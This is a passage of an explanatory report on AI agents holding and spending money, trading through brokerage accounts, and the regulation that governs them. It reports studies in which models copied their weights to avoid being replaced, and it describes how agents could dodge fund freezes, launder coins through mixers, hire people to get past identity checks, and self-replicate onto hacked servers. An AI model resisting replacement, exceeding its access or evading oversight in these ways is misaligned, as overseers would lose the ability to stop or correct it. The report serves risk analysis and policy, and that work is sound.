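| Yearly return needed to break even | 1,029% | 42% |
| Yearly return needed with hourly decisions | 43% | 1.7% |

The yearly figures are for an agent that pays the bill out of each day's profit, which keeps its account at $10,000. They exclude trading fees and losses. Neither of DXRG's fleets found a profitable way to trade, so a typical agent from either could not have covered even the smaller bill.

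But an agent can run for a long time without covering its costs. If it made no trading profit or loss and paid its bills from its capital, the $10,000 would last 35 days with Claude Fable 5 and about 2.4 years with Qwen3.7-plus. With hourly decisions, the Qwen agent could run for more than 50 years at the same prices. A slower pace is realistic, since DXRG's agents on Hyperliquid ran at intervals of 15 minutes to four hours.

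The bill also stays the same as the account grows. A Qwen agent with $1 million would need to earn only 0.42% a year to cover the bill, even if it made a decision every 2.5 minutes. If it could lend out its stablecoins at 4% interest, about $104,000 would cover the bill without any trading. A gift of that size would therefore be enough to fund an agent indefinitely, and Truth Terminal received gifts with a quoted value hundreds of times larger.

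### Keeping control of the money

In most experiments so far, a person or a company could take the money back from the agent. Developers can deliberately give up that power. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an agent running in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read. The agent's passwords and wallet key exist only there, and the developers never had access to them. Outsiders can check that the code inside matches the published version.

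This protects the money better than the agent, because whoever runs the machine can still unplug it. If they do, the funds may become inaccessible to everyone. Marino and Juels worry more about agents that run on a decentralised network of such machines, where no single operator could stop them. Even on such a network, an agent that calls a company's language model stops working as soon as the company closes its account.

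Marino and Juels concede several objections to their claim that nobody can control money on a blockchain, and reply to most of them.

Exchanges that swap crypto for ordinary money often check their customers' identities. An agent could look for an exchange with lax checks or one in a country that doesn't require them, or it could avoid exchanges by paying in stablecoins, which more and more sellers accept.

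The ledger is public, so investigators can follow the money from one address to the next. But an agent could send its coins through a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to withdrawals. An agent that only trades might not attract attention, because its transactions look much like anyone else's.

Stablecoin issuers can freeze funds. Marino and Juels answer that criminals still launder a lot of money through stablecoins, which suggests that issuers miss much of it. An agent could also avoid freezes by holding ether or bitcoin, but then a fall in price could leave it unable to pay its bills.

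Finally, a blockchain's users can agree to rewrite its history. Ethereum's users did so in 2016 to reverse the theft of about 3.6 million ether, but that took the agreement of most of the network, so it is hardly a practical response to one misbehaving agent. Some smart contracts also have an "escape hatch" that lets someone stop or change them, but an agent that writes its own contract could leave that out.

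These replies show that evasion is possible, since human criminals manage it, but not that an agent could do it reliably. Launderers often rely on false documents and accomplices with bank accounts, and many still get caught. An agent would need to avoid mistakes for as long as it ran, because the ledger records each one permanently.

### Buying computing power and help

Renting a server may involve an identity check too. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of tests measuring whether models could obtain resources, steal model weights (the files that make up a trained model), copy themselves onto new computers and stay there. The five models it tested could rent servers from cloud companies but had trouble with identity checks. For a similar reason, METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has tested whether models can set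 up a bitcoin wallet. Marino and Juels argue that access to a blockchain should count as a dangerous capability in itself, because an agent that can acquire crypto can acquire most other things.

To be independent of AI companies, an agent would have to run an open model on its own hardware. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 can run on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that would cost $17,520 a year, or 175% of a $10,000 account. The agent would need about $438,000 earning 4% interest to cover it. For a single agent, this is much more expensive than paying an AI company for decisions, but several agents could share the machine.

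An agent may find it easier to hire a person than to pass an identity check. Ayrey set up the wallet for Truth Terminal, hired a team and created an organisation to hold its assets, and he did so openly because he liked the project. A sympathetic or well-paid person could also rent servers for an agent in their own name, which would avoid the check but give the authorities someone to find and question. Marino and Juels add that many sellers wouldn't know their customer was an AI. A smart contract makes it more likely that they won't know, since the seller can rely on the payment without asking who is paying.

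### Resisting shutdown

The owner of a single agent can switch it off, but if the agent has copied itself onto other people's computers, somebody has to find and stop every copy. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could copy themselves this way. They told each agent to break into another computer, copy a model and its harness there, and start the copy running.

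| Model | Release date | Attempts that produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 33% |

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82. With only 36 counted runs, the true rate for Opus 4.6 could be from about 65% to 90%, but the increase from 6% over nine months is far too large to be due to chance. Models released later in 2026 are even stronger.

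The Claude and GPT agents installed an open Qwen model instead of copying themselves, because their own weights are on their makers' servers. The copies would therefore have been less capable than the agents that made them. Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of attempts. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help after the first prompt.

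Such copies would keep spreading if each one made enough attempts. If every copy makes *k* attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, the number of copies grows when *k* × *p* is greater than 1. At a success rate of 33%, four attempts per copy would be enough. At 6%, the rate for a larger Qwen model on its third jump, it would take 17.

Real targets would be much harder to break into. Air and colleagues gave every target a single simple flaw and no defences. They told the agent which computer to attack, though it had to find the flaw itself. Each computer also had a GPU large enough to run the model. Outside the laboratory, the owners of such expensive machines tend to notice when someone else is using them, as Alibaba did through its firewall. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that 2025 models were improving at several of the abilities needed for replication, but only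 in controlled and simplified environments.

These tests measure ability, because the researchers ordered the models to replicate. There is less evidence about whether models are inclined to replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a cluster of computers and came under operational pressure. They also cite Meinke and colleagues (2024), who found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that they would be replaced. Both studies used situations designed to bring out the behavior, so they show that it can happen without a direct order, but not how often it would happen in ordinary use.

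Anthropic and OpenAI have given replication less weight in their safety rules even as success rates have risen. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards. Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and removed it from the policy's thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved replication to a research category in its framework, so by May 2026 a model's ability to replicate no longer determined whether OpenAI could release it.

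### From a persistent agent to a catastrophe

Software that is almost impossible to remove does not necessarily cause a catastrophe. The Conficker worm infected millions of Windows computers from 2008 onwards, and some were still infected years later, but the damage stayed limited. A language model could do much more than a worm, since it can look for new weaknesses and change its approach when defenders respond. The harm it could cause would depend mainly on what it could do with its time and computing power, such as whether it could carry out major cyberattacks. Money would not give it those abilities, but it could pay for tools and people to make up for some of the gaps.

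Money matters most to an agent of middling ability. The agents in Air and colleagues' experiments paid nothing for the servers they took over, so an agent that is very good at hacking might not need a wallet. An agent that can't break into well-defended computers would have to rent servers, so its funds and its ability to pass identity checks would matter a great deal. Keeping agents away from crypto would therefore do more to contain weaker agents than the strongest ones.

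A person could also start the chain on purpose. A criminal might give an agent money, an open model with its safety training removed and instructions to keep running, so that it had funds and a harmful goal from the outset. Marino and Juels cover this under misuse, and it requires no assumption that a model would seek money or resist shutdown of its own accord. They recommend testing agents before giving them crypto, capping their spending, requiring other parties to co-sign transactions and building kill switches into the contracts they create. These safeguards depend on the developer choosing to adopt them, which a criminal would not do, so stopping that agent would depend on the exchanges, stablecoin issuers and server companies it relied on.

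## Robinhood, Coinbase and Binance open accounts to agents

Most of the agents described so far traded in contests or on platforms built for agents. During 2026, large brokers and crypto exchanges began letting ordinary customers connect an agent to their accounts. The customer usually connects an outside agent, such as Claude or ChatGPT, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a model use other companies' software. The model gets a list of tools for tasks such as looking up a stock price or placing an order.

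Crypto exchanges were the first to open to agents. According to Asianet Newsable's *Kraken Reportedly Targets Retail Traders With Agentic Trading*, Bitget upgraded its agent tools in March, and the exchange Gemini (unrelated to Google's model) opened accounts to agents in late April. The US stockbroker Robinhood followed on May 27, Coinbase in June and Binance in August. By late August, the German broker Scalable Capital, which has more than a million customers according to Fortune (2026), had also opened its platform to AI assistants.

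### What an agent can do in each account

| | Robinhood | Coinbase | Binance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can trade | Stocks only at launch | Crypto, futures, US stocks | Crypto, futures |
| Borrowing or leverage | No short sales at launch; margin unclear | Futures, and perpetuals for eligible customers | Margin loans and futures |
| Withdrawals | No tool for them | None, except small payments for data | Never available |
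| Main limit | Money in a separate account | Optional caps on orders | Money in a separate sub-account |
| Approval of each trade | Customer can waive it | Depends on the AI app | On by default |
| How to stop it | Disconnect button | Revoke the connection | Emergency stop |

Robinhood's account allowed the narrowest range of trades. According to *Trading with your agent*, an agent could place only "long" stock orders, so it could buy shares and sell them again but could not bet on a fall in price. The agent trades in a separate account, and Robinhood (2026) says it can use only the money the customer deposits there. The launch announcement describes spending limits for a credit card that agents can use, but no limits on individual trades.

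The agent's read access is much broader than its trading access. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, the agent can read the account numbers, holdings and transaction history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. A prompt injection on a web page might therefore extract that information, even though the agent could not move the money.

Coinbase lets agents trade much more, including over 900 pairs of crypto assets, as well as futures and US stocks, which it added after the June launch. It advises customers to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it only with what they are willing to risk. But separate portfolios work only for buying and selling crypto itself. US futures, one of the riskiest products, are available only in the default portfolio, so a customer who wants an agent to trade them must give it access to that portfolio.

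Coinbase also lets customers cap the value of each order and of all orders in the past 24 hours, but it sets no caps by default. Its servers enforce both caps, and nothing the agent writes can change them. The daily cap still applies if the agent splits a large order into small ones. However, the caps don't limit losses. With a daily cap of $1,000, an agent could buy $1,000 of the same coin every day for ten days, and the customer would then lose $3,000 if the price fell 30%. When the product launched in June, Coinbase compared it to handing over a gift card instead of a bank account, but the limits on trade size and spending were not yet available, and Coinbase said they would come "soon".

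Agents on Binance can borrow on margin and trade futures. They work in a sub-account that only the customer can fund, and Binance gives them no way to send money to an outside address. The technology site tbreak reports that trading on the exchange has no separate cap, so the limit is the amount in the sub-account. OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026), another AI-generated entry, criticises the lack of built-in loss limits.

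A deposit limits how much an agent can put at risk, but an agent using leverage can lose that money much faster. None of the three companies' guides describes a switch that halts an agent after it loses a set amount.

### Who approves a trade

Robinhood promises that agents will preview orders "when appropriate". An agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it to act without asking. At launch, customers could turn on a setting that required their approval for every credit card purchase, but Robinhood announced no equivalent for trades. Approval of trades therefore depended largely on what the customer told the agent.

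At Coinbase, whether customers are asked to confirm an order depends on the AI app they use. In the company's tests, Claude previewed an order and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed it in one step. Claude's desktop app refused most of the orders that its web version placed. Coinbase's guide also mentions confirmation cards in ChatGPT, so the behavior may also depend on how the app is connected. A customer could lose the approval step by switching apps, without changing any setting at Coinbase.

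Binance's guide describes an agent that restates each order and waits for the customer to approve it. According to tbreak, customers can also let the agent run without approval once they set its permissions, which suggests that approval is only the default.

Kraken's redesigned consumer app, by contrast, recommends trades based on a customer's goals but leaves the decision to the customer. NPinvestor's *Kraken renoverer app med AI-drevet investeringsassistent* reports that the app cannot trade on its own and that the user must approve every recommendation. According to CFOtech, the app explains what it is doing, then waits for approval. Revolut also requires customers to approve each trade when they connect an AI assistant to its crypto exchange, though neither company's requirement ensures that customers check trades carefully before approving them.

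Kraken's tool for developers is much less strict. Kraken's *Your agent can trade now* calls it experimental software and recommends starting with paper trading. By default, the tool asks for approval of each live order, but a developer can turn this off. Some AI apps can't display the request, and in those, according to Kraken, the order goes through when the model sets a field called "acknowledged" to true. The model can therefore approve the order itself, unless the AI app has its own human check. If the user enables the funding tools, an agent can also start withdrawals, which none of the other three companies allows.

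In September, Robinhood added its own agents to its app, according to Asianet Newsable's *HOOD Stock Drops 5% After-Hours*. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, written for employees testing an earlier version, describes a "Trade Approvals" switch. With the switch off, the agent could run scheduled tasks as often as every minute and trade each time, or up to 390 times in a normal US trading day. The terms also allowed for margin accounts, in which customers can lose more than they invested. The version customers received may differ.

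### Stopping an agent and paying for its losses

Robinhood customers can disconnect an agent with one tap. Coinbase customers must revoke the connection in their account's security settings, because deleting a chat doesn't end the agent's access. They can also set a spending limit of zero, which pauses new orders but still lets the agent close positions.

Binance's emergency stop disconnects every agent, cancels all orders and closes all positions in the sub-account. This immediately ends the risk from leveraged positions, but closing everything in a falling market can mean selling at a very bad price. Disconnecting an agent without closing its positions leaves the customer with whatever it bought and the risk of further losses. Kraken's developer tool has a "dead man's switch" that cancels open orders if the agent's program stops communicating. This helps if the program crashes, but not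 if the agent is running normally and making bad trades.

All three companies make the customer responsible for losses, though whether a broker can leave the whole loss with its customer is a legal question. Robinhood said in its launch announcement that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, but it also promised that support staff can review exactly what a customer asked an agent to do. These statements are hard to reconcile, because the customer gives those instructions in another company's app. Binance's Jeff Li was more direct, telling TechCrunch that "we really cannot see the reasoning" behind a trade, according to Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs*.

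### Paying for services with x402

Agents can also pay for services through x402, named after 402, the web's code for "payment required". An agent requests data from a website, and the site returns a price. The agent's software signs a stablecoin transfer for that amount, and the site checks the payment and grants access.

Coinbase's agents can use x402 to buy market data and research from approved providers, at up to 5 USDC per payment. The payments are irreversible, and a successful payment does not guarantee usable data. A user can tell an agent to spend no more than 1 USDC in total, but Coinbase's servers do not enforce that limit. An agent that made one 5 USDC payment every minute would spend 7,200 USDC a day unless another account limit stopped it.

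Money spent on a payment is gone for good, but the customer loses no more than the price, so a cap on payments limits losses directly. Capping orders is less direct protection, because a trade turns the money into another asset, which may lose value weeks later. Bad swaps are by far the larger danger in Binance's separate wallet for agents, where the daily limits are $20 for x402 payments and $50,000 for token swaps, according to tbreak.

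Coinbase also has a separate wallet that an agent can use to pay for x402 services. Coinbase does not let the agent send USDC from it to other addresses or raise its own spending limits, so an agent with only this wallet could not have made the transfers that emptied Lobstar Wilde's and Grok's wallets. An attacker might still set up a paid website and persuade the agent to buy from it, but the agent could spend only up to the customer's limit.

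### How many people use the accounts

Robinhood had about 27 million funded customers when it launched AI stock trading, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026), and Binance has more than 300 million registered users, according to tbreak. Both figures cover all account holders, so they don't show how many let agents trade. Asianet Newsable's report on Robinhood's third-quarter results gives no number for agent accounts.

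NPinvestor, citing Cointelegraph, reports an estimate by the research firm Chainalysis that agents had made more than 100 million payments on Base, Coinbase's blockchain. Growth in the number of payments had levelled off, but larger payments had become more common. The total doesn't measure trading or show how many people or agents were involved. An agent that paid for data every minute would make about 526,000 payments a year, so about 190 such agents could produce 100 million in a year.

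### The case for delegation, and the critics

The companies argue that a model that can analyse a portfolio is more useful if it can also trade. Coinbase gives the example of an investor who wants to reach a target mix of coins over several months, with an agent buying each time prices fall by a set amount. Robinhood suggests that an agent could check whether a portfolio has too much money in one industry and rebalance it. Kraken's Kamo Asatryan told CNBC that ordinary investors should be as well informed as professionals. Kraken argues that these investors tend to buy at peaks and sell at lows because they fear missing out.

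Some of this doesn't require a language model, since investors can already schedule purchases or leave orders at chosen prices. One of Coinbase's examples is also a poor strategy. In it, an agent studies 30 days of hourly prices, finds the time of day when ether was cheapest and buys at that time every day. Thirty days give only 30 prices for each hour of the day, and one hour will have the lowest average even if there is no pattern. There is also little evidence that agents resist the fear of missing out, and those in DX Terminal Pro rushed into FEET while its price was rising.

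Robinhood's remark that official access replaces "workarounds or unofficial APIs" is a better argument. Without official access, someone determined to use an agent might give it the password to their main account. A separate account with no withdrawal tool is much safer.

Coinbase's Lincoln Murr made a more ambitious case to CNBC, saying that giving agents money would extend their capabilities to "pretty much anything on the internet" (quoted in OraCore's *Coinbase for Agents turns AI into a trader*). Marino and Juels consider access to crypto dangerous for much the same reason. But the trading accounts mainly put the customer's savings at risk. They give agents little of the independence that worries Marino and Juels, because a company holds the money, the agent can't withdraw it, and the customer can cut off access.

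Critics say the companies opened access without evidence that agents would trade safely. InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* raised questions about oversight and investor protection at the May launch. By September, FINRA, which oversees US brokers, was warning that trading agents can act beyond their authority, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

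In their launch announcements, neither Robinhood nor Coinbase reported how agents had performed with real money, which supports the critics. Coinbase's guide includes useful tests of whether a model places the order a customer requested, but they don't measure how it behaves over weeks without supervision. Kraken's developer tool has a checklist for moving a strategy from paper trading to a live account, but Kraken also explains how to go live by changing one command.

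The companies could answer that brokers don't make human customers prove they can trade well either. But human customers make different mistakes at different times, while agents that run on the same model may make the same ones. The comparison site Finder advises using Robinhood's product only with money a customer can afford to lose. That is reasonable advice for an account that holds only stocks bought without borrowing, where the loss can't exceed the deposit, but it is less reassuring for leveraged trading from a customer's main portfolio.

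## Who answers for a trade that nobody approved?

Brokers' and exchanges' terms make customers responsible for their agents' trades, but those terms do not override the law. Who has to prevent a bad trade, and who pays for it, depends largely on where the agent trades.

Suppose an agent decides to buy $1,000 worth of a thinly traded asset. A fault keeps the purchase out of its next prompt, so it repeats the order, 200 times in ten minutes. The buying pushes up the price, which then drops to 10% below the average the agent paid. If nothing stops the orders, a trading firm with plenty of capital builds a $200,000 position and loses $20,000. A retail customer with $10,000 in cash runs out of money after ten orders and loses $1,000. On a decentralised exchange, $10,000 can back all 200 orders at 20 times leverage. Under the Hyperliquid rules in the first section, liquidation would begin after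 a fall of about 2.6%. Half the deposit would be gone by then, and in a thin market the trader could easily lose the rest.

| | Trading firm | Customer's agent at a US broker | Agent on a decentralised exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests it | The firm | No clear duty on anyone | No clear duty on anyone |
| Who limits its orders | The firm and its broker | The broker, for credit and obvious errors | The exchange's code, for leverage |
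| Who monitors it | The firm | The broker, for market abuse; otherwise the customer | The owner |
| Who can stop it | The firm or its broker | The customer or the broker | The owner |
| Who bears the loss | The firm | The customer, unless the broker broke a duty | Usually the owner |

### The US market access rule

The main US protection against a runaway order in the stock market is Rule 15c3-5, the "market access rule", which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders to exchanges under the broker's name without any checks. A broker with access to an exchange must now have automatic controls that reject:

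- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit
- orders whose price or size looks like a mistake, and apparent duplicates
- orders from people without permission to trade, or in securities they may not trade

The broker must generally control these checks itself, and its chief executive must certify every year that the checks comply with the rule. Nobody has to approve individual orders, so an agent can choose every trade as long as ordinary code can block it. A well-set duplicate check would catch the runaway agent after a few orders, but the broker sets the exact thresholds.

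FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) has a chapter on the market access rule and a new one on generative AI. FINRA requires brokers' employees who design trading algorithms to register and pass an exam. This requirement does not apply to the outside developers of a customer's agent.

The rule does not cover futures. The CFTC proposed detailed rules for automated futures trading in 2015 but withdrew them in 2020 and adopted broad principles for exchanges instead. An agent trading perpetual futures on a US exchange is therefore subject to different controls from one buying shares.

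### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, had a fault much like the runaway agent's. Its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and was supposed to stop sending them once they added up to the full amount. A technician had missed one of Knight's eight servers when installing new code. The setting that activated the new code on the others activated a long-abandoned function on that server, which could no longer register that an order had been filled.

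Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes while handling 212 customer orders. It ended up with about $3.5 billion in unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion in unwanted short sales, and lost more than $460 million. Exchanges cancelled some trades in six stocks and let the rest stand.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted positions had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Staff then removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old function there too and made the problem worse.

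The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. The SEC did not have to prove that anyone intended harm or had approved the trades. Knight was at fault because it lacked adequate checks on orders just before they reached the market, had no written procedure for a second person to review the installation, and gave staff too little guidance on handling a serious malfunction. A firm with the same failings could not excuse itself by saying that its AI agent had made the decisions.

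The fine was less than 3% of Knight's loss, which was so large that the firm needed a $400 million rescue within days. The risk of such a loss already gave Knight a far stronger financial reason than the fine to prevent the accident, but it still happened.

### EU rules for trading firms

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, defines algorithmic trading broadly enough to include language models. The definition covers any system in which a computer decides matters such as whether, when or at what price to trade, with little or no human involvement. Article 17 requires firms to test and monitor these systems, limit their orders and notify regulators that they use them. Delegated Regulation 2017/589 contains the details.

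| Stage | What the firm must do |
|---|---|
| Before launch | Test the system away from the live market and have a designated person authorise it |
| At launch | Limit the number of assets, orders and venues, and the size of positions |
| Before each order | Check its price, value and volume, and limit the number of messages |
| During trading | Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds |
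| In an emergency | Be able to cancel any or all unfilled orders immediately |
| Every year | Review the system and test it at twice its busiest recent volume |

One of the controls counts repeated trades. After a set number, the system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. With the counter set at 20, the runaway agent would stop at $20,000 and lose about $2,000. The power to cancel all orders would help much less, because it cannot undo trades that have already gone through. Even with that power, Knight would still have held billions of dollars in unwanted positions.

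As in the US, a person approves the system but not each trade. However, a trader and separate risk staff must monitor the system whenever it is sending orders, so a firm cannot leave an agent unattended overnight. The duty to authorise substantial updates could be difficult to meet for firms using language models. DXRG revised its prompt 24 times in the three weeks before it launched DX Terminal Pro, and each major revision might have needed new tests and authorisation. The same problem arises when a provider updates its model, since the trading firm may not know what changed.

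These duties apply to investment firms. A private person who connects an agent to a brokerage account generally isn't one.

### A customer's agent at a US broker

The market access rule also applies to orders from a customer's agent, because it covers whichever broker sends the order to an exchange. That broker may be a wholesale trading firm rather than the customer's own. But the rule is designed to protect brokers and markets from bad orders, not to keep customers from buying bad investments. Ten purchases of $1,000 would not exceed a cash account's credit limit, and to a computer they could look like a customer deliberately splitting a larger purchase.

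A separate US rule, Regulation Best Interest, requires brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment. If an outside agent picks the stock, the broker can argue that it recommended nothing. The agent's developer may be giving advice, and US law generally requires people in the business of giving investment advice for pay to register. Publications that offer the same advice to everyone are exempt, but that exemption probably doesn't cover an agent that reads a customer's holdings and then trades for them.

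Foster and Sherman (2026), two members of Congress, and five colleagues raised these problems in a June 23 letter to the SEC. They asked when a developer must register, whether using an outside agent changes a broker's duties, and whether the SEC required protections such as order-size limits and transaction logs. They also urged the SEC to revisit a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in predictive technology, which the agency withdrew in 2025. They asked for a reply by July 31, but the SEC had not publicly answered two weeks after that deadline.

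US regulators' general position is clearer. The law firm Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) concludes that existing rules for brokers and advisers apply to agents. FINRA published observations on agents on January 27, 2026, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* adds no new requirements. Applying existing rules helps where a broker has a clear duty, such as monitoring for manipulation, but it does not create a duty to test a customer's model.

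A broker cannot use its terms of service to escape its duties under the Securities Exchange Act, because Section 29(a) voids any agreement to waive compliance with that law. A customer could therefore have a good claim if the broker ignored an order to disconnect the agent or failed to enforce a limit it had promised. If the agent made a poor trade that it was allowed to make, the customer would usually bear the loss. The fund that protects customers when a US broker fails does not cover bad trades.

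### The stricter British position

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) gave firms more explicit instructions in its November guidance, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. A regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible even if someone else supplied the AI, according to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*. Firms must understand how much autonomy a system has and be able to control its risks in real time. They should also work out how to recognise a customer's agent, check what it has permission to do, and decide whether to accept payments from a wallet it controls.

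Penalties for breaking existing rules can include fines, bans on individuals and prosecution, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. The FCA also warned that a company needs authorisation if its agent provides a regulated service, whatever the company calls itself. Meta launched its Muse agent in Britain that week without the access to bank balances and investments that it has in the United States. Meta wants to connect it to banks after talking to regulators and getting any necessary licences, according to Cyprus Mail's *UK financial watchdog warns tech firms over AI agents offering financial services* (2026).

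Firms can be held responsible for their suppliers' models without knowing how those models behave. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) describes a survey by the Bank of England and the FCA in which 105 firms answered the full questionnaire. Firms relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for 81% of the most important outside systems. Although 80% of firms used agents, only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. British regulators therefore have very little experience with the kind of agent this debate is about.

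### On a decentralised exchange

Agents trade on Hyperliquid without a broker, so the owner or the agent's operator has to add any checks beyond the exchange's own leverage rules. Suing the exchange is difficult because it may be unclear who runs it, and the developers can argue that they only published software.

Investors sued Uniswap's developers over scam tokens that other people had created. A US judge dismissed the case in 2023, comparing the suit to one against the maker of a self-driving car that someone used to rob a bank. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of the federal securities claims in 2025 but sent some state claims back to the lower court. The case concerned other people's fraud, so it does not protect a developer whose own trading agent malfunctions.

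Decentralisation does not fully protect a venue either. In 2023, a US court ordered Ooki DAO, an online collective that ran a leveraged trading platform, to pay about $644,000 and shut down. The CFTC won by default because the collective did not defend itself. In 2024, the CFTC fined Uniswap's developer $175,000 because its website had let people trade certain tokens with built-in leverage. Both penalties were for offering an illegal product, and neither case required a venue to compensate anyone for an agent's bad trade.

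In October 2026, the CFTC asked for comments on a new framework for retail crypto trading. According to Mondaq's *CFTC Seeks Comment On A Tailored Federal Framework For Retail Crypto Trading*, the agency's initial view is that trades through blockchain protocols typically deliver the asset to the buyer and so fall outside the framework. The agency could still use its powers against fraud and manipulation in those trades. A perpetual future never delivers the coin, so a platform offering perpetual futures could not use that exception.

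An SEC order of September 17, 2026 lets approved participants trade tokenised shares in automated on-chain pools under a five-year exemption, according to Mondaq's *The Innovation Exemption Arrives*. A venue that approves its participants can identify an agent's owner and shut the agent out. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) leaves a larger gap because it does not cover fully decentralised services that have no intermediary.

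### What a stablecoin issuer owes

A stablecoin issuer's duties are mainly to keep the coin worth a dollar or a euro. An agent's owner might still ask the issuer for help, since it is the one identifiable company behind the money.

The GENIUS Act, which takes effect no later than January 18, 2027, requires US stablecoin issuers to hold a dollar of safe assets, such as cash or short-term government debt, for every dollar of their coins in circulation. They must publish their redemption policy and may not pay interest simply for holding the coin. They must also be able to freeze or destroy coins, and must do so when they receive a lawful order that identifies the coins or accounts with reasonable precision. The law gives theft victims a way to obtain a freeze through the courts, but does not require an issuer to act on a victim's phone call or replace stolen coins.

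MiCA has applied to stablecoins since June 2024. An issuer of a coin tied to one official currency must be a bank or a licensed electronic money company. The issuer must redeem the coin at face value whenever its holder asks, and cannot pay interest. MiCA also makes companies that hold customers' crypto liable for losses they cause, for example through a security failure, up to the market value of the lost coins. An owner who keeps the key on their own computer has no such company to claim against.

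Laws that require stablecoins to be redeemable don't help after a bad trade. If an agent spends 10,000 USDC on a worthless token, the seller now holds the USDC and can redeem every coin, as the law requires.

### Whether an owner can plead ignorance

Whether a firm broke rules on controls depends on the precautions it took, but fraud and manipulation cases often depend on what someone knew or intended, which is harder to establish when nobody chose the trade. Hall (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets* that securities law often assumes that an identifiable person made a decision and formed an intent.

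US securities fraud generally requires intent to deceive or manipulate, or recklessness, which means ignoring a danger so obvious that the person must have been aware of it. US law also bans "spoofing" in futures markets, which means placing an order while intending to cancel it before it trades. Michael Coscia made about $1.4 million in under three months in 2011 with a program that did this. His programmer testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy", and a jury convicted him. Prosecutors could prove his intent from his instructions for the program, without showing what he was thinking at each trade.

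An owner who tells an agent to create a false impression of demand is in much the same position as Coscia. If the owner asks only for profit and the agent works out spoofing by itself, the owner probably lacks intent the first time. That defence quickly weakens if the exchange sends a warning, or if the owner sees hundreds of large cancelled orders and leaves the agent running. Refusing to look at the records may not protect the owner, because US courts can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as if they knew it.

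The agent's written reasoning would be useful mainly as evidence of what the owner could have known. DXRG found that its models chose tokens partly by name while citing market data, so an innocent reason in a log does not prove that the agent traded for that reason.

US insider trading law generally requires a breach of a duty of trust, either by the trader or by the person who supplied the tip, and a trader who receives a tip must have known or had reason to know of the breach. Under the SEC's Rule 10b5-1, liability also usually depends on whether the trader was aware of the inside information when trading. If Apollo's fictional agent had received Sally's tip without its owner's knowledge, it is unclear whether the owner would count as aware.

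The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law, treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it. That makes it easier to treat the trade as the owner's own act. It also makes it harder to treat the program's information as the owner's knowledge, whereas an employee's knowledge often counts as the employer's.

Company executives face a more immediate danger. They can defend later trades in their own company's shares against insider trading charges if they set up a trading plan before learning any inside information, and if anyone who later makes decisions under the plan has none either. An agent that can read an executive's email could easily learn about a merger and then trade. The executive would struggle to rely on that defence, even without having told the agent to use the information.

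Ignorance is a weaker defence in the EU. Under its Market Abuse Regulation, trades can count as manipulation if they are likely to give false signals about an asset, and regulators do not always need to prove intent. Criminal cases generally do require proof of intent. In *Spector Photo Group* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice also allowed regulators to presume that anyone who traded while holding inside information had used it, though the trader can rebut this.

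In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whose knowledge counts when a program makes a trade by mistake. A fault at Quoine, a crypto exchange, let B2C2's trading program sell ether for about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they were an obvious mistake. The court considered mainly what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, and ruled for B2C2. That test makes sense for a program that always responds to the same input in the same way. It is less helpful for a language model, because the person who writes its prompt can't predict what it will do.

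Antitrust law has a related gap. A US cartel case requires an agreement, and trading programs that separately learn to hold back from competing may never make one.

### Where regulators stood in December 2026

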